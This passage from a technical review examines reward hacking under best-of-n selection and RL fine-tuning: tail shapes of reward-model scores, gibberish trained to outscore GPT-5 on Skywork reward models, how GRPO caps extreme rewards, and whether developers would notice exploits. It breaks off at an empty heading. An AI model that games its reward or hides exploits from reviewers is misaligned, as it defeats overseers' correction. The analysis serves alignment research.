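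Gui and colleagues prove a version that does hold, in which the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than the curve of average true utility against proxy-reward rank. In the example, average V rises with rank until the top millionth, drops sharply to the worst outputs with the error, and then climbs again. Both curves have two turning points. If average true utility rises and then falls with rank, the best-of-n curve can have only one peak, and stopping there is safe.

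They also show that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of ranks can change average true utility by at most n · δ times the range of V. The flaw therefore has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, and true utility that rises up to some n may still fall at larger n. One of their simulations shows that the decline can start late even without any cap. With bounded utility and Student-t errors, theory predicts that true utility eventually returns to its base value in every setting they tried. At n = 512, it was clearly falling with the heaviest tails but still rising with 30 degrees of freedom, where the error distribution is nearly normal.

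In experiments, Khalaf and colleagues found the rise and fall in true reward that their theorem allows. In one, they took 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where true reward fell as the proxy rose. Under best-of-n, average true reward increased with n and then declined. They also tested soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n draws at random, with weights that grow exponentially with their scores. When tuned, it achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50, even when the proxy and true reward disagreed on only the top 5% of responses.

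In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues used one reward model as the true reward and trained much smaller models to imitate its preferences. They used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Under some of these proxies, true reward rose and then fell, while under others, selecting by the proxy never improved it. These experiments don't show whether true reward would have recovered. The proxy in the earlier test was wrong even at its highest values, and the 12,600 responses in this one reveal little about outputs with a surprisal above 9.4 nats.

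### When the error depends on true utility

A permanent fall doesn't require a heavy tail. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls toward zero. The highest scores of the two groups are about equal when

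n = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

If correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25, the formula gives n of about 3,000. If the incorrect answers' standard deviation is 1.1 instead, n is about 5 · 10^21. Whether anyone would ever see the decline therefore depends on a small difference in spread, which would be hard to measure precisely. The formula roughly estimates the n at which incorrect answers catch up, and accuracy starts to fall at a somewhat smaller n.

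Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for normal errors whose spread depends on true utility. As n grows, true utility approaches the level at which the error varies most. If that level is below the base average, best-of-n ends up worse than a random draw from the base policy, which can't happen in the limit of Theorem 5. In simulations of this kind, a proxy that ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time could still cause a decline. Their limit assumes that errors have no maximum. In a finite output space, the final value is again that of the top-scoring outputs. With these errors, however, taking more samples shifts selection toward the group of outputs with the most variable errors, and that group may contain nothing good.

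Kwa and colleagues also use dependence to explain an earlier finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimizing hard against small reward models lowers true utility. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed light-tailed, so independent errors should not have caused a decline.

Gui and colleagues looked for such declines in public data on 13 reward models and five tasks whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, responses in the top eighth of proxy scores were correct less often than average. All six involved MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and dropped by 6 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the first extra sample onward, by 8 to 17 points in total. These failures appeared at very small n, so they don't require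 extremely rare outputs or extremely large errors. On the other four tasks, the top eighth was never worse than average, but 32 responses per prompt are too few to reveal a flaw that affects one output in a million.

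## How extreme are the rewards of real reward models?

In the measurements published so far, real reward models don't give the enormous scores that a power law would produce. The tails of sampled scores mostly fall off about as fast as those of a normal or exponential distribution. When researchers scored every possible one-token answer, no answer scored far above the rest. But a search has found gibberish that a leading reward model scores far above good answers. Whether a KL penalty would keep such text rare depends on how probable the whole set of similar outputs is under the base policy, which none of these studies measured.

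### Scores of sampled outputs

The earliest evidence is from 2024, when Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens drawn uniformly at random. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B Chat, each beginning with five random tokens.

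They compared the scores with known distributions on probability plots, where data from the reference distribution form a straight line. For Starling they also plotted the Hill estimator, which estimates a power law's index from the largest values.

| Scores | Against a normal distribution | Against an exponential | Hill estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia model, random tokens | close | not shown | not shown |
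| Starling, texts by Llama | close, with a left skew | lighter | never settles |
| Starling, random tokens | heavier | unclear, with one outlier | about 0.20 over part of the plot |

They called the last result ambiguous but consistent with a light tail. They gave more weight to the texts Llama generated, because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

Taken at face value, a Hill estimate of 0.20 means a power law with index 5, but as described earlier, an exponential sample can give a similar estimate. Which shape is correct matters little within the sample but a great deal beyond it. As surprisal rises from 10 to 100 nats, a normal reward grows about threefold, an exponential one tenfold, and a power law with index 5 by a factor of e^18, or about 66 million, unless it reaches its maximum first. The samples stop near the start of that range, because 30,000 draws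 reach only about 10.3 nats and 16,000 reach about 9.7.

For the random tokens, even those 10.3 nats are relative to a base policy that picks tokens uniformly. Llama would almost never write such a sequence, so that sample shows how Starling scores nonsense, which may have little to do with what optimizing Llama would produce.

The standard method for estimating tail shape could have settled part of the question using the same scores. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model of the tail nor checked its stability, though their Hill plots are an informal stability check. The distribution's shape parameter ξ is positive for a power law, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a tail that ends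 at a maximum. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the excesses over the threshold, so the method avoids the Hill estimator's dependence on an arbitrary zero point.

The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. The top 5% of 30,000 scores would give 1,500 excesses and a standard error of about 0.03, small enough to distinguish a ξ of 0.20 from zero.

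Such fits can also mislead, as Zhou's experiments show. They used toxicity scores instead of rewards. Four chat models each continued 30,000 prompts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and both fits passed a goodness-of-fit test. With all 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

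The full samples gave ξ between 0.9 and 1.2 for the top 5% of scores, which would be very heavy tails. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the estimates for the top 1% lay between −0.18 and 0. Zhou treats the first result as an artifact of the maximum at 1. But for small p the log-odds are close to ln p, so an exponential tail in the log-odds is a power law in p until p gets near 1. Both sets of estimates can therefore be right, each for its own scale. For a reward model, the relevant scale is that of the reward maximized in training, because the KL penalty is weighed against that reward.

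More recent samples also look light-tailed. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, had a small Llama model complete partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem and scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2. They show two examples with 5,000 completions each. The bulk of each distribution is irregular, but the upper tail follows a normal curve closely enough that they use the curve to predict best-of-n rewards at larger n. Their samples reach 8.5 nats, but if the curve held out to 30 nats, an output that rare would score about 7.4 standard deviations above the curve's mean.

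Tails also vary from prompt to prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated a tail index from 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found a wide spread. But they use "heavy" differently. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. In their model, a response comes within a distance u of the maximum with probability u^(1/κ). For κ = 2, one response in ten is within 0.01 of the maximum, while for κ = 0.1 it is one in 10^20. A high κ therefore means top scores are common, so it isn't evidence of rare, extreme rewards. The spread still matters for pooled samples like those of Kwa and colleagues, because an unusual prompt with a long upper tail would contribute too few scores to notice.

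Experiments on heavy-tailed rewards have used artificial rewards. Zhang and colleagues made theirs from ordinary reward-model scores, applying a power transformation in one experiment and adding noise in another.

### Every one-token answer

When answers are limited to one token, every possible answer can be scored. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to score every one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Google's Gemma 2 have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. Scoring every token, including those a chat model would rarely produce, would reveal any overrated token that a sample could miss.

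The ten models score on very different scales. Their average scores range from −30.4 to 16.6, and their standard deviations range from at most about 0.03 to 3.5. Relative to the spread of scores, the same β would be over 100 times stricter for one model than for another. All ten distributions have a longer upper tail than lower tail. Their skewness ranges from 0.07 to 1.76, compared with 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for an exponential one.

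Christian and colleagues list the highest and lowest scores for two of the models. In the model based on Gemma 2 2B, variants of "love" scored highest, at about 4.6, compared with an average of −5.3 and a minimum of −9.6. In the one based on Llama 3.2 3B, "freedom" scored highest, at 3.4, compared with an average of −6.8 and a minimum of −11.4. The best token in both models is six or seven standard deviations above the average, while the worst is only about three below. These distances are approximate because the published averages and variances cover only the tokens that the ten models share.

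The next table compares the top scores with the typical largest value in a random sample of the same size from three standard distributions.

| Standard deviations above the mean | 256,000 values | 128,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Actual best token | 7.0 (Gemma-based) | 6.3 (Llama-based) |
| Exponential distribution | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Power law x^(−3) | 81 | 64 |

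The real maximum is higher than a normal distribution would give, lower than an exponential would, and far lower than a power law would. No single token scores far above the others. In the Gemma-based model, the second-best score is within 0.1 of the best, and about 20 tokens are within 0.7. In the Llama-based model, the top five are within 0.16.

Some of the top-scoring answers are still errors. One 8-billion-parameter model's 20 highest-scoring answers included an end-of-text marker and code fragments such as "InterruptedException".

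Under a base policy that picks tokens uniformly, the best token in the Gemma-based model has an extra reward of 9.8 and a surprisal of 12.5 nats, or 0.79 units of reward per nat. The 20 or so best tokens together have a slightly lower average extra reward of 9.4, but their joint surprisal is only 9.4 nats, so they offer more reward per nat, at 1.0.

A chat model's next-token distribution is far from uniform. For all three instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models that Christian and colleagues checked, "Love" was the most likely first token of the answer. A policy could therefore move toward this reward model's top answers with very little KL divergence. This does no harm here because those answers are sensible. Tokens that a reward model overrates can also be common. For eight of the ten reward models, scores on this prompt rose with a word's frequency in English, which has nothing to do with whether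 it is a good answer.

There are 65 billion possible two-token answers, so Christian and colleagues used a search to find high-scoring longer strings with the Gemma-based model. The best three-token string they found scored 9.4, and a longer one, for a slightly different prompt, scored 9.7. From one token to three, the number of possible outputs grows from 256,000 to about 10^16, while the best known score rises by 4.9 points, or 3.5 standard deviations of the one-token scores. The search may have missed better strings, but its results are very different from the earlier doubling pattern.

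### The highest scores that searches have found

Kwa and colleagues also searched for high scores, by repeatedly swapping tokens in a 133-token string and using the reward model's gradients to choose the swaps. Their best string, mentioned earlier, scored 2.24 with Starling, against an average of −0.33 for texts by Llama 2 Chat. (Their printed formula has the average as +0.33, but the result they give is correct only for −0.33, so a minus sign has dropped out.)

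The string's surprisal under Llama was 1,340 nats, or about 10 per token. For comparison, 133 tokens picked uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 have a surprisal of 1,380 nats under the policy that picks them. A policy that outputs the string 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like Llama, has a KL divergence of about

0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

and gains

0.01 · (2.24 + 0.33) = 0.026

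in average reward. Keeping only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's own outputs would have the same KL divergence. If the scores are normally distributed, this would raise the average by about 4.9 standard deviations. The string's reward per nat is 2.57/1,340, or 0.0019. The earlier figure of 0.0014 used the printed sign.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search the whole space and that better methods might find heavier tails. A stronger search, against different reward models, has since found much higher scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy without a KL penalty to maximize the score of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The policy learned to produce gibberish of up to 2,048 tokens, full of repeated fragments from several languages. They repeated the experiment with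 another reward model in the same series, based on Qwen3 8B.

| Average score | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Gibberish from the best attack | 43.8 | 16.9 |
| Share of gibberish scoring above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt | 100% | 97.9% |

With the Llama-based model, the gibberish scores 2.3 times as far above random tokens as GPT-5's answers do, and with the Qwen-based model, 1.5 times as far. These are serious failures, but the scores are far from the thousandfold or millionfold extremes in the power-law examples.

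High scores like these aren't evidence of a heavy tail either, because a search can show that a score exists, but the tail's shape depends on how many outputs reach it. For each prompt, Zhang, Huo and colleagues scored eight random sequences with the Llama-based model, and the highest and lowest were 1.8 points apart on average. If such scores are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.64, which puts the gibberish 73 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, a score that high has a surprisal of about 2,700 nats. Any particular sequence of 2,048 tokens has a surprisal of about 24,000 nats when the tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 128,000, so even with a normal tail, around e^21,000 sequences would score as high as the gibberish.

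The scores also depended on length in a way that tests on short outputs would miss. In a second version of the attack on the Llama-based model, where responses scored 33.6 on average, the researchers also scored truncated responses. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, but including the last 256 tokens raised the score above 30. A reward that added up small contributions from each token could not rise that much over 256 tokens.

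Zhang, Huo and colleagues don't report how probable the gibberish is under an ordinary chat model, so its reward per nat can only be estimated. The estimates below use GPT-5's average reward in place of the base policy's, which makes the extra reward 26.3. A weaker base policy would probably score lower, making the extra reward larger.

| Assumed surprisal per token | Surprisal of 2,048 tokens (estimate) | Reward per nat (estimate) |
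|---|---|---|
| 10 nats, as for the Starling string | 20,500 nats | 0.0013 |
| 1 nat | 2,050 nats | 0.013 |
| 0.1 nats | 205 nats | 0.13 |

The last row could be realistic for repetitive gibberish. Language models predict repeated text well, so its average surprisal per token could be far below that of random tokens. At β = 0.1, the extra reward outweighs the KL penalty if the total surprisal is below 263 nats, or 0.13 nats per token. At β = 0.01, the limit is 1.3 nats per token.

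### One string or a whole set

All these figures assume a policy that always produces one particular string, so they overstate the KL divergence that exploitation requires. If a chat model's typical text has a surprisal of 1 nat per token, a policy that always gave the same typical 133-token answer would have a KL divergence of 133 nats from the base policy. But a policy can give ordinary answers with zero KL divergence by spreading its probability over them just as the base policy does.

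As in the takeover condition, the relevant surprisal is that of the whole set of outputs that share the flaw. This set may contain only one string.

Suppose the Starling string's extra reward of 2.57 came from a feature that other texts could share. Kwa and colleagues didn't investigate which tokens produced the score, so the last two rows of the next table are hypothetical.

| What the high score requires | Surprisal | Reward per nat | KL divergence if 1% of outputs have it |
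|---|---|---|---|
| This exact string | 1,340 nats | 0.0019 | 13.3 nats |
| A certain four-token ending, at 10 nats per token | 40 nats | 0.064 | 0.34 nats |
| A habit found in one answer in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 0.37 | 0.014 nats |

The gain in average reward is between 0.023 and 0.026 in every row, but the KL divergence falls by a factor of nearly 1,000. At β = 0.1, the exact string would never be worth using all the time, but the habit would be worth using all the time unless other outputs gave nearly as much reward for less KL divergence.

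The gibberish from Zhang, Huo and colleagues is clearly one of many high-scoring variations on a way of writing that the trained policy had learned. The policy produced eight responses per prompt, of which the lowest-scoring averaged 42.8 and the highest-scoring 44.5. We don't know how much probability a chat model gives to all of these variations together, but it could be far more than it gives to any one of them.

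More common flaws can have a much smaller surprisal. Zhang, Huo and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models overrate long and flattering answers, which chat models often produce. If a reward model gives 1 point too much to a style found in 5% of answers, the surprisal is 3 nats and the reward per nat is 0.33, about 170 times that of the Starling string. An error this small and common wouldn't look unusual in a histogram of scores.

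### What is known about the upper end

Most of the evidence points toward light tails, at least as far out as samples reach, with Starling's scores on random tokens the main doubtful case. Li, Qian and Mou found a normal upper tail in samples scored by a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, while the search by Zhang, Huo and colleagues found gibberish that Skywork-Reward-V2 scored far above GPT-5's answers. Both findings can be true, because the gibberish may be much too rare to appear in 5,000 samples.

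The searches also give a lower bound on the range of a reward. Before training, the Llama-based model gave the attacking policy's outputs an average score of −18.2, so the range is at least 62 points. At β = 0.1, a range of 62 points by itself rules out a takeover only by sets with a surprisal above about 620 nats. For some architectures, anyone with the weights could compute an upper bound on the range, as described earlier, but none of these studies reports one.

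The evidence is thinnest for sets with a surprisal between about 10 nats and a few hundred. They are too rare to show up in ordinary samples, and a search finds only individual members. At β = 0.1, a set at 50 nats needs an extra reward of just over 5 to outweigh its KL penalty, and the gibberish has five times that. None of the measurements described here show whether any set at 50 nats has such scores.

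### From the reward's tail to the error's tail

The theorems about catastrophic Goodhart depend on the error X, but all of these measurements are of the proxy reward U. Kwa and colleagues regard a light-tailed reward as strong evidence of a light-tailed error. They note that U could be light-tailed while X and V are both heavy-tailed, but consider this unusual.

Since X = U − V, the error can exceed x only if U exceeds x/2 or V is below −x/2. Therefore

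P(X > x) ≤ P(U > x/2) + P(V < −x/2).

If the reward U has a light upper tail and true utility V has a light lower tail, the error X = U − V also has a light upper tail, whether or not X and V are independent. For X to be heavy-tailed while U is light-tailed, there must be outputs whose true utility is low enough to cancel out their enormous errors. Independence rules this out, because if V is above −c at least half the time, then P(U > x) is at least half of P(X > x + c), so a heavy-tailed error would make the reward heavy-tailed too.

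Without independence, the exception may be less unusual than Kwa and colleagues suggest. Suppose an answer contains a mistake that will cause a disaster, so its true utility is −1,000, but the reward model gives it an ordinary score of 1. The reward model's error is then 1,001. A reward model with a limited range makes errors like this whenever the possible harm is much larger than its range. If harms are heavy-tailed, the errors are too, even if the scores are light-tailed. Tilting depends only on U, so the optimized policy neither favors nor avoids such answers.

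Under the looser notion of a tail used for finite output spaces, a light-tailed reward can still be badly wrong about the outputs that score highest. If the gibberish is no more useful than GPT-5's answers, the reward model's average error is at least 26 points higher on the gibberish than on those answers, whatever the shape of the tail.

Christian and colleagues also compared their ten reward models with human judgments from a website where 12,515 people had compared about 7,500 things, people and concepts in pairs. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) averaged only 0.29. People ranked "Universe" first, while the models placed it around 320th on average. Ranks can't reveal a heavy tail, since no item can be off by more than about 7,500 places, but the item a model ranks first is the one a strong optimizer would choose. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional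 love" first. Another ranked "Sports bra" first, so best-of-n with that model would return "Sports bra" given enough samples from the list.

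## Does training find and exploit rare outputs with extreme reward?

Training does find outputs that a reward model overrates, and in some experiments the policy ended up producing little else. But none of the training runs described below produced the kind of policy the heavy-tail theorems describe, which has a very high average reward and almost no KL divergence. Such a policy relies on outputs that sampling is unlikely to produce, and the algorithm used in most of these runs limits how much any single reward can affect training.

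### From existence to reachability

Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues shows that policies with high reward and low KL divergence exist. Training has to reach them by sampling. The policy generates some answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

With the power law x^(−3) and a threshold of a million, the base policy produces an output above the threshold once in 10^18 answers, but the low-KL policy in the proof of Theorem 1 does so about once in 100,000. A training run that samples a million answers from something close to the base policy has about one chance in 10^12 of producing such an output.

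Training changes the policy it samples from, so an output's surprisal under the base policy doesn't determine whether training will find it. Suppose a string of 100 tokens has a surprisal of 1,000 nats, with each token contributing 10 nats given the ones before it. Direct sampling would need about 10^434 draws to produce it. Now suppose that each correct token raises the reward a little. The first one turns up after about e^10, or 22,000, draws. Updates make it common, and the second then takes about another 22,000. The whole string takes about 2.2 million draws, because the waiting times add up instead of multiplying. If only the complete string earns extra reward, no reward signal favors the correct tokens until the whole string has been sampled.

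Whether training reaches a rare output therefore depends on which outputs it can find along the way, and you can't determine this from the shape of the tail. In the doubling pattern described earlier, twenty repetitions have a base probability of about 10^(−12). But training could easily progress toward them, because five repetitions occur once in 1,000 answers and already earn a reward of 32, and each further repetition is only four times rarer. Training would almost certainly miss the isolated one-in-a-billion glitch, also described earlier, even though the optimal policy at β = 10 produces little else.

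The gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found is a real case of such a climb. The average score rose from −18.2 to 43.8 during training. But the search began among gibberish, because the attacking policy wrote ordinary language and a fixed random permutation of the vocabulary replaced each token with another before the reward model scored the text. Some of these outputs were already successful, with about nine of the 800 responses beating GPT-5's answers before any training. The run shows that training without a KL penalty can climb gradually to extreme scores, but not that a chat model under a KL penalty would abandon ordinary text to reach them.

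Kwa and colleagues think training could drift toward rare, severe exploits if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how large the resulting errors are. Making the errors larger raises the reward without using more KL divergence, and the policy gives up quality in exchange. If the reward has a maximum, the errors can grow only until they reach a limit. After that, the policy can gain more from exploitation only by exploiting more often, which uses more KL divergence.

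### Would anyone notice?

The forum post that preceded the published proofs originally warned that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the base policy by watching its actions. A commenter objected that training can't teach a model to produce extreme outputs without sampling some of them. People who read only a small fraction of the samples might miss these outputs, the commenter argued, but rewards large enough to change the policy despite being so rare should be trivial to catch as outliers. The commenter allowed one exception, which is that a model that had come to pursue high reward for its own sake might work out how its reward is calculated and then produce an extreme output that never occurred in training.

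The author who replied called the criticism fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult". He still worried about future training that optimizes better and that people can't inspect. For example, an agent might simulate situations internally instead of acting them out, so no extreme reward would appear in a log. He added that he had no particular sense that the field was moving in this direction.

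Simple arithmetic supports the commenter. If an exploit appears in a fraction q of answers and adds c to the average reward, its extra reward must be c/q. An exploit that adds 10 points to the average while appearing once in 100,000 answers must score a million points above the rest, and anyone who sorts the rewards will see it. A maximum reward also limits how rare an exploit can be if it is to raise the average by a given amount. The gibberish scores about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers, so it must make up about 4% of all answers to raise the average by 1 point. Someone who read 100 answers at random would then have a 98% chance of seeing at least one gibberish answer.

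The check can still fail if developers compare a response's reward only with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. By the end of the gibberish run, the eight responses to a prompt typically scored within 2 points of each other, so none stood out. Developers would have had to compare the rewards with those of the starting policy or of good answers to see the problem. Sorting rewards also doesn't help catch small errors that affect many answers, like the slightly overrated style described earlier.

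### How GRPO limits an extreme reward

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G responses and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − m) / s,

where R_i is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

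The advantages in a group add up to zero, and their squares add up to G. If one advantage is a, the other G − 1 must add up to −a. Their squares then add up to at least a²/(G − 1), which is the value when they are all equal. So

a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, and therefore a ≤ √(G − 1).

In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed √7, or 2.65, however large the reward.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove this bound and point out that an extreme reward also inflates the standard deviation, which erases the differences among the other responses. The next table shows this for a group in which seven responses score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

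| Reward of the eighth response | Its advantage | Gap in advantage between the responses scoring 7 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.53 | 2.62 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.65 | 0.00002 |

In the heavy-tail construction, an output with probability c/t and reward t contributes c to the average reward, however large t is. Under plain policy-gradient training, its average contribution to the policy update would also stay near c. Under GRPO, that contribution is at most 2.65 · c/t, which goes to zero as t grows. GRPO also weighs the KL penalty against the advantage instead of the reward, so a given β doesn't mean the same thing as it does in the takeover condition.

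The limit depends on details of the implementation.

- If the code divides by G − 1 when it calculates the standard deviation, the limit for a group of eight is 2.47, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, works out.
- In a group of two, only the sign of the reward difference survives, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026).
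- *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a setup for agents that pools every step of every attempt before standardizing. With up to 200 values in the pool, the limit rises to about 14.
- A variant called Dr. GRPO has no such limit. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that it subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the last row of the table, the eighth response would have an advantage of about 875,000.

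Other implementations divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that each group's share of the total squared advantage then equals its share of the reward variance. A single group with an extreme reward can therefore account for nearly all of the squared advantage.

Standardizing within a group also enlarges tiny differences. If seven responses score the same and the eighth scores 0.001 more, the eighth gets the full 2.65. So even when every response in a group exploits the same flaw, GRPO pushes the policy toward whichever exploits it slightly better. The cap keeps one extreme score from dominating an update, but it doesn't stop the policy from moving steadily toward an exploit that keeps appearing in its samples.

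### What clipping costs

Developers can also limit extreme rewards by clipping them. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can mislead an agent whose true returns are heavy-tailed, such as a stock trader. Suppose a safe strategy always earns 1, while a risky one earns 2 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 1,000 in the other. The risky strategy loses about 8 on average. If rewards are clipped to between −5 and 5, its average becomes 1.93, so it looks better than the safe one.

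GRPO makes the same mistake without any clipping, because normalizing rewards within each group limits the effect of rare large losses as well as absurdly high scores. If each group of eight has four safe trades and four risky ones, nothing goes wrong in 96% of groups, and the risky trades get an advantage of +1 and the safe ones −1. Nearly all the other groups have one disaster, which gets −2.65, and the other seven trades, both safe and risky, get about +0.38. The risky strategy's average advantage over all groups is +0.95, so training moves toward it.

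### Training on artificially heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang, Li and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of KL penalties under heavy-tailed rewards. They compared the KL penalty with penalties based on Rényi divergence, using the artificial rewards mentioned earlier.

Rényi divergence has an order α, and KL divergence is the limit as α approaches 1. For α = 2 it is

ln Σ π(y)² / π0(y).

In the earlier example of a power law capped at a million, a policy gained about 10 points with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. Its Rényi divergence of order 2 is much larger, at 4.6 nats. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence bounds the reward gain for tails that fall like exp(−x^θ), including the heavy ones.

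For the experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on conversations and used it as the base policy. The proxy reward came from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they trained on public human preference data. They used a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, only for evaluation, as a stand-in for true utility. They trained with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, with β = 1 and Rényi orders from 1 (KL) to 10. Every 10 steps, they evaluated the policy on 128 held-out prompts.

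Before training, they shifted and rescaled the proxy reward using its mean and scale on the base policy's answers to 256 prompts. They then raised its absolute value to the power κ and kept the sign, with κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10. This preserves the ranking of answers but makes extreme rewards more extreme.

| Rescaled score | κ = 6 | κ = 8 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
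| 2 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 729 | 6,561 | 59,049 |

If the original scores are normally distributed, the new ones have tails with θ = 2/κ, which is heavy for all three larger exponents.

With the KL penalty and κ above 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, but the evaluator's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and above, the evaluator's score typically rose and leveled off. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that Rényi penalties are more reliable when rewards are heavy-tailed.

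### How far this tests the theorem

The collapse is a real failure of the KL penalty, but it isn't the one that Kwa and colleagues proved possible.

| | Proxy reward | KL divergence | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies in the theorem | as high as desired | close to zero | close to the base policy's |
| KL runs with κ above 1 | rises | grows | rises, then collapses |

A run that confirmed the theorem would show a huge proxy reward while the policy had barely changed. The results from Zhang, Li and colleagues look more like ordinary over-optimization, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found without any artificial tail.

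The takeover condition suggests a simpler explanation, that the KL penalty was too weak for the transformed reward. If scores are normally distributed, answers scoring above 3 together have a surprisal of 6.6 nats. Without the transformation, they yield about 0.45 units of reward per nat, so β = 1 keeps them rare. With κ = 8, they yield at least 990 units per nat, and β = 1 barely penalizes them. A policy that optimized this reward would move far from the base policy and concentrate on the answers the proxy scores highest, as it would with the original reward and a tiny β. To separate the effect of the tail from that of a weak penalty, the experiment would need KL runs with a much larger β.

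The comparison with Rényi penalties has a similar weakness, because some of the added stability may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, and KL divergence is the order-1 case. With β fixed at 1, a Rényi penalty of order above 1 is therefore at least as strict as the KL penalty. If a policy raises an output's probability from 0.1% to 10%, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats, while the Rényi divergence is 2.4 nats at order 2 and 4.3 nats at order 10.

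Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that occasional extreme rewards dominate the updates. But they sampled only four responses per prompt, and in standard GRPO this limits every advantage to √3, or about 1.73, even for a reward of 59,049. The transformation still changes which differences matter. Suppose four responses have rescaled scores of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

| Score | Advantage, κ = 1 | Advantage, κ = 8 |
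|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | −0.52 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.73 |

With κ = 8, training treats the second-best response almost as badly as the worst and learns only from the top one. This could make the policy exploit the proxy's errors even if no reward were extreme.

The evidence that the rewards became heavy-tailed also has limited relevance, because it concerns the lower tail and the theorem concerns the upper one. For κ = 8 under the KL penalty, Zhang, Li and colleagues report that the average of exp(−0.4r) over the transformed rewards r was about 5.8 million, compared with 1.8 for the original rewards. Because of the minus sign, very low rewards make this average large. Their figure for how fast the average grows implies that the lowest transformed reward was about −47.5, which corresponds to a score of about −1.6 before the transformation. A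 standard normal variable falls below −1.6 about once in 20 draws, so a moderately poor answer was enough to produce the huge average.

They repeated the experiment with heavy-tailed random noise added to the reward instead of the power transformation. The results again looked stable, but the settings they list for this version include only Rényi orders from 2 to 10, so there is no KL run to compare with. The noise also averaged zero for every answer, so no policy could gain by exploiting it.

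### Training on rewards found by attack

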